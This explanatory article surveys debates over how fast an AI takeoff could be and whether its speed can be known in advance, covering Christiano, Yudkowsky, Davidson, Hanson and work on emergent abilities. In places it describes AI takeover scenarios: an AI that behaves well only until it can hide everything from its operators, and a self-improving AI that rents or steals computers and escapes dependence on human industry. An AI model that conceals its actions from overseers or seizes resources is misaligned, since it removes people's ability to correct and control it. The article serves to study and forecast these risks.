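# Whether the Speed of an AI Takeoff Can Be Tested in Advance, and What Past Technologies Show

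## What takeoff speed means

In artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the transition from AI with limited influence to AI that far exceeds human ability or transforms the world. Takeoff speed is the calendar time between a stated start point and a stated end point of this transition. The practical question is whether, if AI becomes far more capable than people, there will be years of visible warning, and whether anyone could know this beforehand. Some researchers expect weaker systems to change the world for years before the strongest arrive. Others expect most of the change to come in one short step that earlier trends would not have shown. Still others think the speed follows from quantities that people can estimate in advance.

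Tom Davidson, who built one of the main models of takeoff speed, explains in his *Takeoff speeds report* why the speed matters for planning. A faster takeoff leaves less time to react to the first clear evidence of danger, and less time for safety research on systems that resemble dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. Progress also has less time to spread, so a single developer is more likely to end up far ahead. If the difficulty of building human-level AI is fixed, a faster takeoff also means that it arrives later, because weaker systems do less to speed up the work.

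### Fast, continuous, gradual

A process can be continuous, with no single step that stands out, and still be over within months. Suppose that all AI systems together do 1/4,096 as much research as human scientists, and that the amount doubles every month. AI research output then rises steadily by about 2.3 per cent a day. After six months AI does one sixty-fourth as much research as people do, after nine months an eighth, after twelve the same amount, and after fifteen eight times as much. Anyone with the monthly figures could have extrapolated this growth, but someone judging by the visible results would have noticed little until the last quarter of the first year. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point with Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart on the face hardly differ in height but the face is still dangerously steep.

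*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure well above what past progress would lead one to expect. It measures the size of a discontinuity by the years of earlier progress that the same gain would have taken. If chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new one was 500 points above the trend, that would be a discontinuity of ten years. The size depends on the curve that the analyst fits to past progress, which AI Impacts says it chooses by judgement. The choice of curve can also determine whether an advance counts as discontinuous at all. World output over the last 10,000 years roughly fits one hyperbolic curve, on which growth itself keeps speeding up, so *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* allows that one could call the whole history continuous.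 The same essay notes that the industrial revolution was sudden on a scale of millennia.

A discontinuity also doesn't have to affect the world quickly. A laboratory could make ten years' worth of progress on some measure overnight, and the rest of the world could still take thirty years to use it.

Most people who ask about warning want to know whether a takeoff would be gradual. A takeoff is gradual if weaker systems visibly change the world or speed up AI research well before the strongest systems arrive. A gradual takeoff may still last only a few years. In a sudden takeoff, most of the change comes in a short step that earlier trends did not show.

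Growth in what AI can do also differs from growth in its effect on the world. Davidson treats these as separate takeoffs, and either can be faster. Regulation and caution might hold back very capable systems for decades, so that their effect is slow even though the capability came fast. Or regulation might keep AI almost entirely out of the economy until a system that nobody controls takes power by force, in which case the effect would be more abrupt than the growth in capability. Physical limits also constrain the effect. In Davidson's growth model, even an infinite supply of AI thinking raises world output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stay fixed.

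Experts also expect a large gap between capability and effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report whose first draft came largely from language models, cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These are arrival dates, not takeoff speeds, but the difference suggests that people who disagree about "when" or "how fast" may have different events in mind. Sarma and colleagues add that much disagreement remains even when people use the same definitions.

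### Where the clock starts and stops

The oldest of the definitions in common use comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). His clock starts when a machine reaches roughly human level and stops when one is radically superintelligent. As the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* summarise the chapter, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not exclude a slow one. (A takeoff of three weeks falls between the bands, which suggests how roughly he meant them.)

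Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks the main dispute is over what AI will do to the world before superintelligence exists. In 2018 he proposed a test based on economic output. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with a recent rate of about 3 per cent. In effect, a slow takeoff is one in which the world passes through a stage of very rapid growth before reaching extreme growth. The rule is also motivated by history. In estimates of past world output, Kokotajlo found only two apparent cases of a doubling without a slower one of this kind before it, both earlier than 3000 BC.

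Davidson's own measure concerns capability. In the model he published with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, takeoff speed is the time from when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so a plumber's choice of what to try next counts. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means employers would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run a replacement for every person who does the task.

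He admits that the 20 per cent starting point is fairly arbitrary. At 5 per cent, one success such as automated driving might be enough to reach the threshold, and by 50 per cent AI might already be transforming the world. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it paid for human labour, so 20 per cent of that labour was worth about $10 trillion a year.

Davidson's best guess for this interval is three years, with a 10 per cent chance of less than about four months and a 10 per cent chance of more than twenty years. He expects the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take less than one year. Bostrom's definition of takeoff covers only that last step, so by his definition this takeoff would be moderate or fast, even though Davidson set out to model what people had been calling a *slow* takeoff.

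### Christiano's rule on two invented series

In a hypothetical economy, AI produces 0.1 units of output a year and everything else produces 100. Everything else grows by 3 per cent a year. AI output triples every year in one version and grows fivefold every year in the other.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output, AI part triples | 100 | 103 | 107 | 112 | 121 | 140 | 192 | 342 | 783 |
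| Total output, AI part grows fivefold | 100 | 104 | 109 | 122 | 175 | 428 | – | – | – |

With tripling, output more than doubles in four years, from 112 in year 3 to 342 in year 7. It first doubles within one year in the following year, from 342 to 783, so this series narrowly satisfies the rule. With fivefold growth, output first doubles within one year between years 4 and 5. It had risen by only 75 per cent in the four years before that, so this series fails the rule.

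In both series the AI part grows at a constant rate, without a jump. People who followed AI revenue in the second economy would have seen it grow fivefold four times in a row before total output exploded. The rule would still classify their takeoff as fast despite this warning. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains why: AI hardly shows up in total output until its share is large. In the fivefold series that share is 2 per cent in year 2, 10 per cent in year 3 and 73 per cent in year 5.

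A much darker scenario would also fail the rule. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the sudden view, expects output to stay on trend "up until the world ends abruptly". In his view, slow adoption and regulation would keep weaker AI from affecting the figures, and the AI that finally affected them would not need anyone's permission. Because his scenario and the smooth fivefold series both fail the rule, a failure is little evidence of how much warning there was.

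### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objects to using output as a measure of takeoff speed. He argues that anyone who hopes to reduce the risk should focus on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to influence how things turn out. AI progress causes both that loss and the acceleration of output, but each requires different AI abilities and follows after a different delay, so there is no particular reason for them to happen at the same time.

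He gives several reasons the loss of control could come years earlier. Speeding up the whole economy requires designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, which can take longer than a political or military takeover. AI has to be cheaper than human workers to replace millions of them, but a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to guide a political faction. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best AI research off the market, leaving economic output unchanged.

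Kokotajlo also describes a case in which Christiano's rule is falsely reassuring. A government requisitions the large computing centres and builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Long after the decisive event, output doubles over four years and then in one year, so the takeoff counts as slow under the rule.

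Kokotajlo offers these only as possibilities, and he accepts that the point of no return might also come after growth has picked up. Still, they show that output can be a misleading measure of takeoff speed. He proposes calling a takeoff slow to the extent that certain conditions hold before the point of no return, including smaller failures that people can learn from, widespread alarm about the risk, and several competing projects rather than one. This definition is closer to what people care about but much harder to measure.

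Davidson accepts part of the objection. He keeps output as one measure because it goes along with military power and technological progress, but he calls economic measures lagging indicators and puts more weight on capability. However, as he says, most of the capability quantities in his model cannot be measured directly.

### What observers could check in time

Under Christiano's rule, statisticians can confirm a slow takeoff while it is still under way, as soon as output has doubled over four years without having doubled in any single year. They can confirm a fast takeoff only once output has doubled within a year, and by then the takeoff is largely over.

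People could estimate the start of Davidson's interval as it passed, but they could not measure it directly, because it depends on what employers could profitably automate rather than what they have automated. Market valuations of $10 billion to $100 billion suggested to him that AI could at that time readily automate less than 1 per cent of cognitive tasks. The length of the interval is unknown until it ends. Bostrom's interval is harder to time, because observers would first have to agree that a machine had reached human level, and they would have no time to do so in a takeoff of minutes to days. A discontinuity on a particular measure is the easiest to check, often within days of a new system's release, provided that someone had recorded the earlier trend. It does not show whether anything outside that measure will change.

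Sarma and colleagues instead recommend tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, which they consider the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. The emphasis on AI research comes from an old argument.

### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good made the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966; some bibliographies give 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes Good as writing that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. According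 to Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Later writers moved the starting point earlier, and Muehlhauser (2012) applies the term to the passage from human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. It now means rapidly accelerating AI progress caused by AI improving AI, which might begin while the systems are still weaker than people in many ways. Good's argument doesn't establish how fast the explosion would be, which depends on how long each round of improvement takes and how much it helps with the next. People would have decades to watch the explosion if each round took five years, but almost no time if each took a week.

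## The case for a gradual takeoff

Good's argument starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone and leaves out the weaker machines that people would build first. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the best-known case for a gradual takeoff, is about how those weaker machines would change the world.

### Christiano's argument

A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so someone will be able to build a slightly worse AI before anyone can build an extremely powerful one. Christiano thinks the slightly worse AI would speed up economic growth and add to military strength almost as much as the better one. Companies and governments then have good reason to build and use it as soon as they can. The same reasoning applies to the AI before it, and so on back to much weaker systems. By the time extremely powerful AI arrives, earlier systems will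 already have transformed the world.

Christiano argues for a gradual takeoff from investors' incentives, in a passage he and Yudkowsky later debated. Suppose investors will pay a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to raise half that sum for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, since its owner would make enormous profits in the meantime. Anyone who expects a sudden takeoff has to explain why nobody took those profits.

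Christiano applies the same reasoning to the intelligence explosion. He argues that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is excellent at it, and that researchers will already be working faster with the mediocre AI's help. Yudkowsky answers that "before" could mean five days as easily as five years.

Christiano makes the case more briefly in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, where he claims that the argument has a great historical track record and names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

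### Where the argument could fail

The argument assumes that an almost complete AI would be almost as useful as a complete one. That would be false if general intelligence depended on a key insight that everyone had overlooked, because systems would do little until one had the insight, and that one would do a great deal. Christiano sees no reason to expect this. He thinks past AI applications owed relatively little to single insights. And if generality is very valuable, designers will accept a slow or expensive system to get it, so the first general AI should be a poor one.

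One reader suggested that an overlooked insight might be a new algorithm that suddenly cuts the computation needed to solve a whole class of problems by, say, a factor of a hundred. Christiano asked for examples that had mattered economically and said he would change his view a lot if such leaps were common. The reader could offer only one unpublished case from a niche field.

Christiano considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against a gradual takeoff. Chimpanzees have brains broadly like ours but almost no technology, so an AI with nearly human abilities might also be of little use. He replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas developers will select their systems for usefulness at every stage. This is a fair reason to distrust the analogy, but it doesn't establish how an AI's usefulness rises with its ability.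 Yudkowsky complains that Christiano simply assumes it rises smoothly.

The case for a gradual takeoff also depends on competition, because a developer with a lead of several years could skip the intermediate products or keep them private. Its own staff would see a gradual takeoff, because weaker systems would speed up their research, but everyone else would see only the finished system.

The effects will also appear early only if people can deploy AI without much delay. Christiano expects this delay to shrink gradually as AI improves, from long for current systems to short for very powerful ones. Yudkowsky disagrees, because he expects regulation to keep weaker AI from showing up in output figures. He argues that even flawless translation software would not remove the other barriers to hiring and trading across borders.

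If Yudkowsky is right about this, Christiano's prediction about output fails, but capability could still grow gradually. In a discussion of *Heretical thoughts on AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argues that weak economic effects are evidence for a slow takeoff without economic consequences rather than for a discontinuous one. People would then see the warning in tests of AI systems, but not in economic statistics.

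### Many small innovations

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who debated Yudkowsky on this subject in 2008, argues that innovation in general gets most of its value from many small improvements by many firms and researchers. One AI project could get far ahead of the rest only if it found an unusually large improvement that its rivals lacked. If AI advances through small improvements, as other fields do, ability should rise across the industry at roughly the same time.

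Hanson cites as evidence research on how unevenly importance is distributed among innovations. One measure is how often academic papers are cited. A few papers receive very many citations and most receive few, but the inequality is similar across fields, and Hanson sees no sign that AI is an exception. Citations are a rough measure because they reflect other researchers' attention rather than gains in what machines can do. A typical pattern also allows rare exceptions, and Hanson grants that nuclear weapons and the origin of humans may have been two.

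Hanson's view concerns where change happens more than how long it takes. He expects rapid change once AI can replace almost all workers, but spread across the world economy rather than starting from one system. Part of his dispute with MIRI is over whether general AI will be a distinct product invented at a particular time and place.

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion but thinks Hanson's claims about messy systems with many parts are unnecessary and even distract from the strongest part of the case. He argues that even if a single compact method produced general intelligence, someone could still build a weaker version first.

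### Adoption over decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, defend a much slower version of the gradual view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between AI methods, the applications companies build with them, and the adoption of those applications. A new method may spread among researchers within months. Turning it into a reliable product takes longer, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this last stage to take decades, as it did with electricity.

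"AI as Normal Technology" notes that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. It also cites a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, which slows adoption even when later tools are better.

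Christiano's argument depends on the delay before deployment shrinking as AI improves, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will shrink much where mistakes have serious consequences. Their case is strongest for hospitals, courts and other institutions that answer to regulators and the public. It applies less well to AI research, because an AI company can give its own engineers a new model as soon as the model is ready. Progress inside AI companies could therefore speed up even if adoption elsewhere takes decades.

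### The time that experiments take

The time that physical tests take also limits the speed of a takeoff, even where nobody resists adoption. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that intelligence cannot remove this time. A brilliant biologist may need fewer experiments than an ordinary one, but still has to wait just as long for the cells in each experiment to grow.

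Luuk makes this precise with a simple model. An agent has an intelligence *b* between 0 and 1. With probability *b* it picks the best available hypothesis to test, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses would lead to progress, the chance that a given test does so is

*b* + (1 − *b*)*r*.

A more intelligent agent's advantage is its chance of choosing a productive hypothesis divided by the less intelligent agent's chance. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, a perfect chooser (intelligence score *b* = 1) makes progress about 5 times as fast as an ordinary agent (*b* = 0.1). If one in a hundred is productive, it makes progress about 9 times as fast. Its advantage never exceeds 10, the ratio of the two intelligence scores, however rare productive hypotheses become.

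Luuk then ran simulations in which a digital test took 1 unit of time and a physical test took 100. The perfect chooser needed 9.4 units to finish in the digital setting and 902 in the physical one, which is about the length of nine tests in each. If every physical test took a month, even the most intelligent agent would need about nine months. Compulsory approvals slowed intelligent agents further. In the digital setting, they cut a very intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8.

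Much of this result follows from Luuk's assumption that intelligence affects only the choice of what to test. A real system might also design quicker tests, run many at once or get more out of existing data. New drugs, materials and weapons would still take time to test, which counts against scenarios in which a superintelligence masters new physical technology within days.

Luuk's argument is weaker against a takeoff that lasts a year. He defines "fast" as minutes to a couple of weeks, so a takeoff of several months would count as slow. He also accepts that purely digital fields allow much faster trial and error, and AI research is largely digital, although its experiments need computing time.

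### How Christiano's estimates changed

In 2018 Christiano gave about a 30 per cent chance to a fast takeoff, as defined by his own rule about doublings of output. He later raised this to between 40 and 50 per cent, although over the same period he became less inclined to expect an abrupt jump, to which he gave less than 10 per cent. Almost all of the remaining probability was on cases close to the boundary of the rule.

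If AI simply substitutes for people, as in the two invented series, the dividing line is AI output growing about threefold a year. Christiano thought at the time that it was growing faster than that, but he expected several things to slow the takeoff. The main one was complementarity, meaning that people and AI together produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. Weaker AI would then raise total output earlier. He thought there was perhaps a 30 per cent chance that one form of complementarity, in which people remain necessary for longer tasks, would be enough to make the takeoff clearly slow. Others replied that complementarity would be too small to matter.

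In the spring of 2023, Paul Christiano described a transition of roughly one year from AI that was already a big deal to accelerating change, followed by further acceleration, according to Stiripesurse.ro's *Viitorul nu sună prea bine*, a Romanian news report. He put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023), but he still expected to have some time. In another interview that year, he put the chance of extremely powerful AI at 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040.

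By September 2026, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano was warning of a loss of control over AI in the very near term. He forecast that AI research would be fully automated in several months to several years, as Mint reported in *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*. He thought the six months after that might bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano called the evidence uncertain.

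He went further in a series of lectures in Toronto that November. In the text, given in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would expect "something like a coin flip". He hopes the figure will be much lower in practice, and says any number is a subjective opinion because there is no quantitative model or set of comparable past cases to draw on.

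Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that the board member's estimate for sustained acceleration had risen in two months from 50 per cent to about two-thirds, on evidence he had little confidence in. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. These figures do not update the earlier estimates of 30 per cent and then 40 to 50 per cent, which were about the order in which two doublings of world output would occur.

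Recent results did much to change his mind. He said that in one set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, the share AI could do acceptably had risen from under 2 per cent to about 40 per cent within a year. He also claimed that AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than the previous decade had. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he suggested machine learning could see similar gains. He granted that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts more money and attention.

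### Gradual and soon

Christiano can hold both views because he argues about the order in which systems arrive and says little about the intervals between them. Suppose that an AI with half the effect of the final system arrives six months before it, one with a quarter of the effect six months before that, and so on. An AI with a tenth of the final effect then arrives about 20 months ahead, and one with a hundredth about 40 months ahead. If the interval is one month, these warning times shrink to about three and seven months. Weaker systems come first in both cases. AI that speeds up research shortens the intervals, so someone who expects a gradual takeoff can also expect its last stages to be very quick.

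*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people will predictably take "slow takeoff" to mean that powerful AI is far away. Christiano meant something closer to the opposite, that AI would have a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky called that framing disingenuous because the date when superintelligence comes within reach is itself part of the dispute. In 2018, Christiano already expected the process to take only a few years and warned that people could easily fail to prepare.

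Events have so far followed the order he predicted. Weaker AI came into wide use before anyone built a superintelligence, and by late 2026 researchers were arguing over how much it had already sped up their work.

His own forecasts make his prediction about output look much weaker. If AI took over within a year of November 2026, it would do so before world output had doubled over any four-year period. Even if the takeover were three years away, output would have to double between late 2025 and late 2029 for his prediction to hold. If growth was about 3 per cent in the first of those years, it would have to average about 25 per cent a year over the next three. Early warning would then have to come mostly from AI research and tests of AI systems.

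His new forecast may also prove too fast. Mother Jones describes the idea that AI could overthrow a government by May 2027 as an outlier even among people who worry about such events, most of whom expect the gravest risks to be a few years away. Such a delay would count against his dates but not against his 2018 argument, which is compatible with a final stage lasting six months or ten years.

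## The case for a sudden takeoff

Yudkowsky accepts that somebody will build a slightly weaker AI before an extremely powerful one, but he doubts that the weaker one will have nearly as much effect. He thinks a small improvement in an AI's design can greatly increase its abilities, and a small increase in its abilities can greatly increase its effect on the world. If so, steady technical progress could end in a sudden takeoff. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, mostly about whether a general AI could improve itself very quickly, a process they nicknamed "foom".

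Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes what he considers a typical case. An AI at a company, university or government starts to improve itself, and the improvements do not level off. The cause might be a new insight or far more computing power than anyone had used before. The AI might take years, months, days or seconds to become superintelligent, and Yudkowsky is very unsure what abilities it would show in the meantime. The AI then designs molecular machines that build whatever it needs, after which it no longer depends on human industry.

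Bostrom partly shares this view. In *Superintelligence* he considers a case where programmers miss one key insight for a long time. The first AI built with it might then go from below human level to far above it, skipping the levels in between. He treats this as one possible route, whereas Yudkowsky thinks powerful technologies normally arrive in something like this way.

### Thresholds

Yudkowsky's main objection to Christiano is that a design with 95 per cent of the right parts may have less than 10 per cent of the full design's effect. He gives several examples (Yudkowsky and Christiano). The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. Nobody launched a currency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. A nuclear pile just short of a self-sustaining reaction gives off very little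 power.

Some thresholds depend on an AI's situation rather than its design. Suppose an AI can hide 95 per cent of what it does from its operators. They would probably catch it if it acted against them, so it has reason to behave well. If it could hide everything, it would no longer have that reason, so a rise of only five percentage points in its ability to hide may change its behaviour completely. Yudkowsky expects the operators to take the earlier good behaviour as a success.

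Christiano replies that inventions usually work badly at first. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a second discussion that month with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he says that the Wrights' aeroplane had to improve a lot before it mattered, and that aviation became more like an industry as this happened. This is a good answer for products that people buy and improve, but it works less well for concealment, because the first AI to hide successfully might do serious harm without any further development. However, AIs that hide badly should come first, and operators who caught one would have a warning if they understood what they had seen.

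### Ten steps

A task with many steps can produce a threshold even if nothing inside the AI changes abruptly. Suppose an AI must get all ten steps of a task right, and its chance of success at each step is *p*, regardless of what happens at the others. It then completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Success at each step | 80% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step task | 11% | 60% | 90% | 99% |
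| Hundred-step task | under 0.001% | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

As an AI's success rate at each step rises from 80 to 95 per cent, it goes from usually failing a ten-step task to usually completing it. Someone who tested only whole tasks would see a jump, but they could have calculated it in advance by measuring the steady improvement on single steps. On a hundred-step task, the jump comes at a higher success rate per step.

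### Emergent abilities in language models

Researchers have had much the same dispute about language models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that a model's average error in predicting text falls predictably as the model gets larger, while particular skills can appear abruptly. In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) correctly answered under 1 per cent of three-digit addition problems. A model with 13 billion parameters got 8 per cent right, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

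In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many examples of abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. They called these abilities emergent and said that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. An addition counts as wrong if one digit is wrong, just as the ten-step task fails if one step fails. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because they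 also saw jumps on classification tasks, where the answer is a single label.

Giving partial credit can reveal that an ability was growing all along, but people often need the whole answer to be right, and a program with one wrong line may be useless. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's result therefore helps forecasters only if they measure the right underlying quantity beforehand and know how it relates to the ability they care about.

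Work from 2025 suggests that performance at particular tasks often doesn't change predictably with scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found a predictable pattern in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely. In *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found one possible reason by training small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, the runs split into a group that had learned the skill and a group that had not, and the share that had learned it changed gradually with model size. A developer who trains only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump in performance and miss the gradual change.

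The formula for the ten-step task can also mislead, because it assumes that the steps are independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that language models made more mistakes on this kind of long task when their input included their own earlier mistakes, although reasoning before answering reduced the problem.

Jumps on single tasks matter less for a takeoff if they come at different times, because the average over many tasks can still rise steadily. In the discussion with Cotra, Christiano said he would test AI on problems of varying difficulty, since AI makes no progress on hard ones for a while and then improves. Yudkowsky pointed to GPT-3, in which many abilities had seemed to arrive together. Christiano answered that its developers had spent about 100 times as much on it as on the previous model. The evidence from language models therefore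 strongly supports abrupt changes in particular skills, but gives much weaker support for a jump in most important abilities at once. Yudkowsky's main example of such a broad jump is the human species.

### Humans and apes

Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the underlying brain technology, but far less than 10 per cent of humans' effect on the world. Evolution selected early humans for skills such as chipping flint and outwitting one another, and brains that could do these things could also, much later, design a nuclear reactor, without separate selection for chemistry, metallurgy and physics. He concludes that a fairly small change to a capable system can make it much more general, so that many abilities arrive together.

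Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for technology, whereas developers will select for usefulness. His argument relies on the fact that a trait can change very quickly while evolution is improving something else. Yudkowsky answers that this is a reason to think AI might develop differently, but not to be confident that it will. Evolution found a very general design close to a much less general one, and developers could too.

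The human case is good evidence that such a design exists. It is much weaker evidence about how many useful but narrower systems developers will build first, and Christiano's argument depends on that.

The two also disagreed about what had changed in the brain. If size explained most of the difference, forecasters might be able to extrapolate AI's ability from computing power. Yudkowsky accepted that intelligence would then be less alarming. He thinks better wiring mattered more, because otherwise elephants or large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first. A larger brain would have used a smaller share of their energy, and elephants already have brains three to four times as heavy as ours.

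Christiano guesses that the main difference between chimpanzees and people was brain size, together with the minor changes that usually accompany it (Christiano and colleagues). He says elephants mostly use their large brains to run large bodies. He adds that brain growth had been speeding up among both birds and primates, so whatever made larger brains worthwhile probably existed long before humans. He estimates from the effect of brain size among people that a chimpanzee should be about four standard deviations below the human average in intelligence, which seems roughly right to him but plainly false to Yudkowsky.

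During this argument, Yudkowsky acknowledged that his view did not strictly require a major design change between humans and their last common ancestor with chimpanzees, although he still expected many smaller ones. This makes the comparison less dramatic than it first appears. He has also made the more careful claim that hominid brains grew because extra brain tissue had become more valuable, presumably because of better wiring. That claim supports the idea of rising returns to intelligence, but not necessarily a single abrupt step.

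### An AI that improves itself

People have used the gains from farming, science and computers to support larger populations and build better tools, but they have never been able to use them to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or redesign how they think. Yudkowsky argues that an AI could do all three, so its growth should be much faster than anything in human history.

He also thinks this makes existing trends unreliable, and cites a warning from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. When the American central bank tried to use this pattern to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the pattern changed. Yudkowsky expects something similar with computer chips. Their steady improvement depended on human engineers who thought at a constant speed. If AIs running on the chips took over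 the engineering, each generation of chips would speed up work on the next.

The central quantity in his account is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much further an AI improves when it uses its improved intelligence to improve itself again. If the return is too low, each gain leads to a smaller one and progress slows to a halt. If it is just high enough to sustain progress, growth resembles that of the world economy. If it is well above that level and the delays between rounds are short, the result is an intelligence explosion.

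Short delays matter a great deal when gains compound. An AI would do better with an investment that returned 0.1 per cent an hour than with one that multiplied its ability a hundredfold in a year, because the hourly returns would compound to more than six-thousandfold over the year. Yudkowsky therefore expects the AI to begin by rewriting its software and renting or stealing computers, which would be faster than waiting for new chip factories.

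Christiano agrees that AI will eventually improve itself very quickly. But he expects it to take over from human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, and sees no reason why it would contribute nothing until it is thousands of times faster. In the simplest version of his model, AI replaces human researchers, and its ability might double once a year for several years, then in six months, then in three months, and so on. If the doubling time kept halving, all the doublings after the last one-year doubling would take one year in total. This would still be a very fast takeoff, but people following the research would have seen AI approach the speed of human researchers beforehand.

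Cotra suggested framing the disagreement more clearly by asking how long a given AI would take to reach superintelligence with no human help. A weak AI never would. Christiano expects the first AI that could do it to need a very long time, and guesses that the time would then halve about once a year. At that rate, an AI that needed two years would come about thirteen years before one that needed two hours, so the slower one would already have finished. Yudkowsky expects AIs to go from never getting there to getting there fairly quickly, with few or no slow cases in between.

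He rejects comparing the two speeds at all, because he doesn't know what one would measure. He doubts that GPT-3 would ever have reached superintelligence, even with a billion times as long to think. He thinks the returns are either high enough to sustain a chain of improvements or they aren't, and that a small difference in design can decide which. Neither man had direct evidence about AI close to that point.

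Yudkowsky and Christiano were closer on duration than their language suggests. Cotra noted that Yudkowsky had allowed anything from two hours to a couple of years for AI to go from below to above human ability, and Christiano expected roughly a couple of years. She thought much of the disagreement was over how much the world would have changed by then because of earlier systems.

### Insights that investors miss

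Christiano's argument from investors' incentives assumes that somebody would have paid for the weaker AI. Yudkowsky thinks this requires investors to know too much, because it implies that nobody could spend a billion dollars on the path to powerful AI before someone else had spent a hundred million on it. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something people could find out but hardly anyone knows or believes. He says many important technologies began this way, as odd prototypes at the edge of a large field.

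His favourite example is AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind that beat leading players at the board game Go. About fifteen people built it using a large company's computers. Other companies were spending billions on better software, but no other team with similar resources was trying to build a system like it. He also points out that governments had no vaccine factories waiting when Covid-19 arrived, although such factories would have been enormously valuable.

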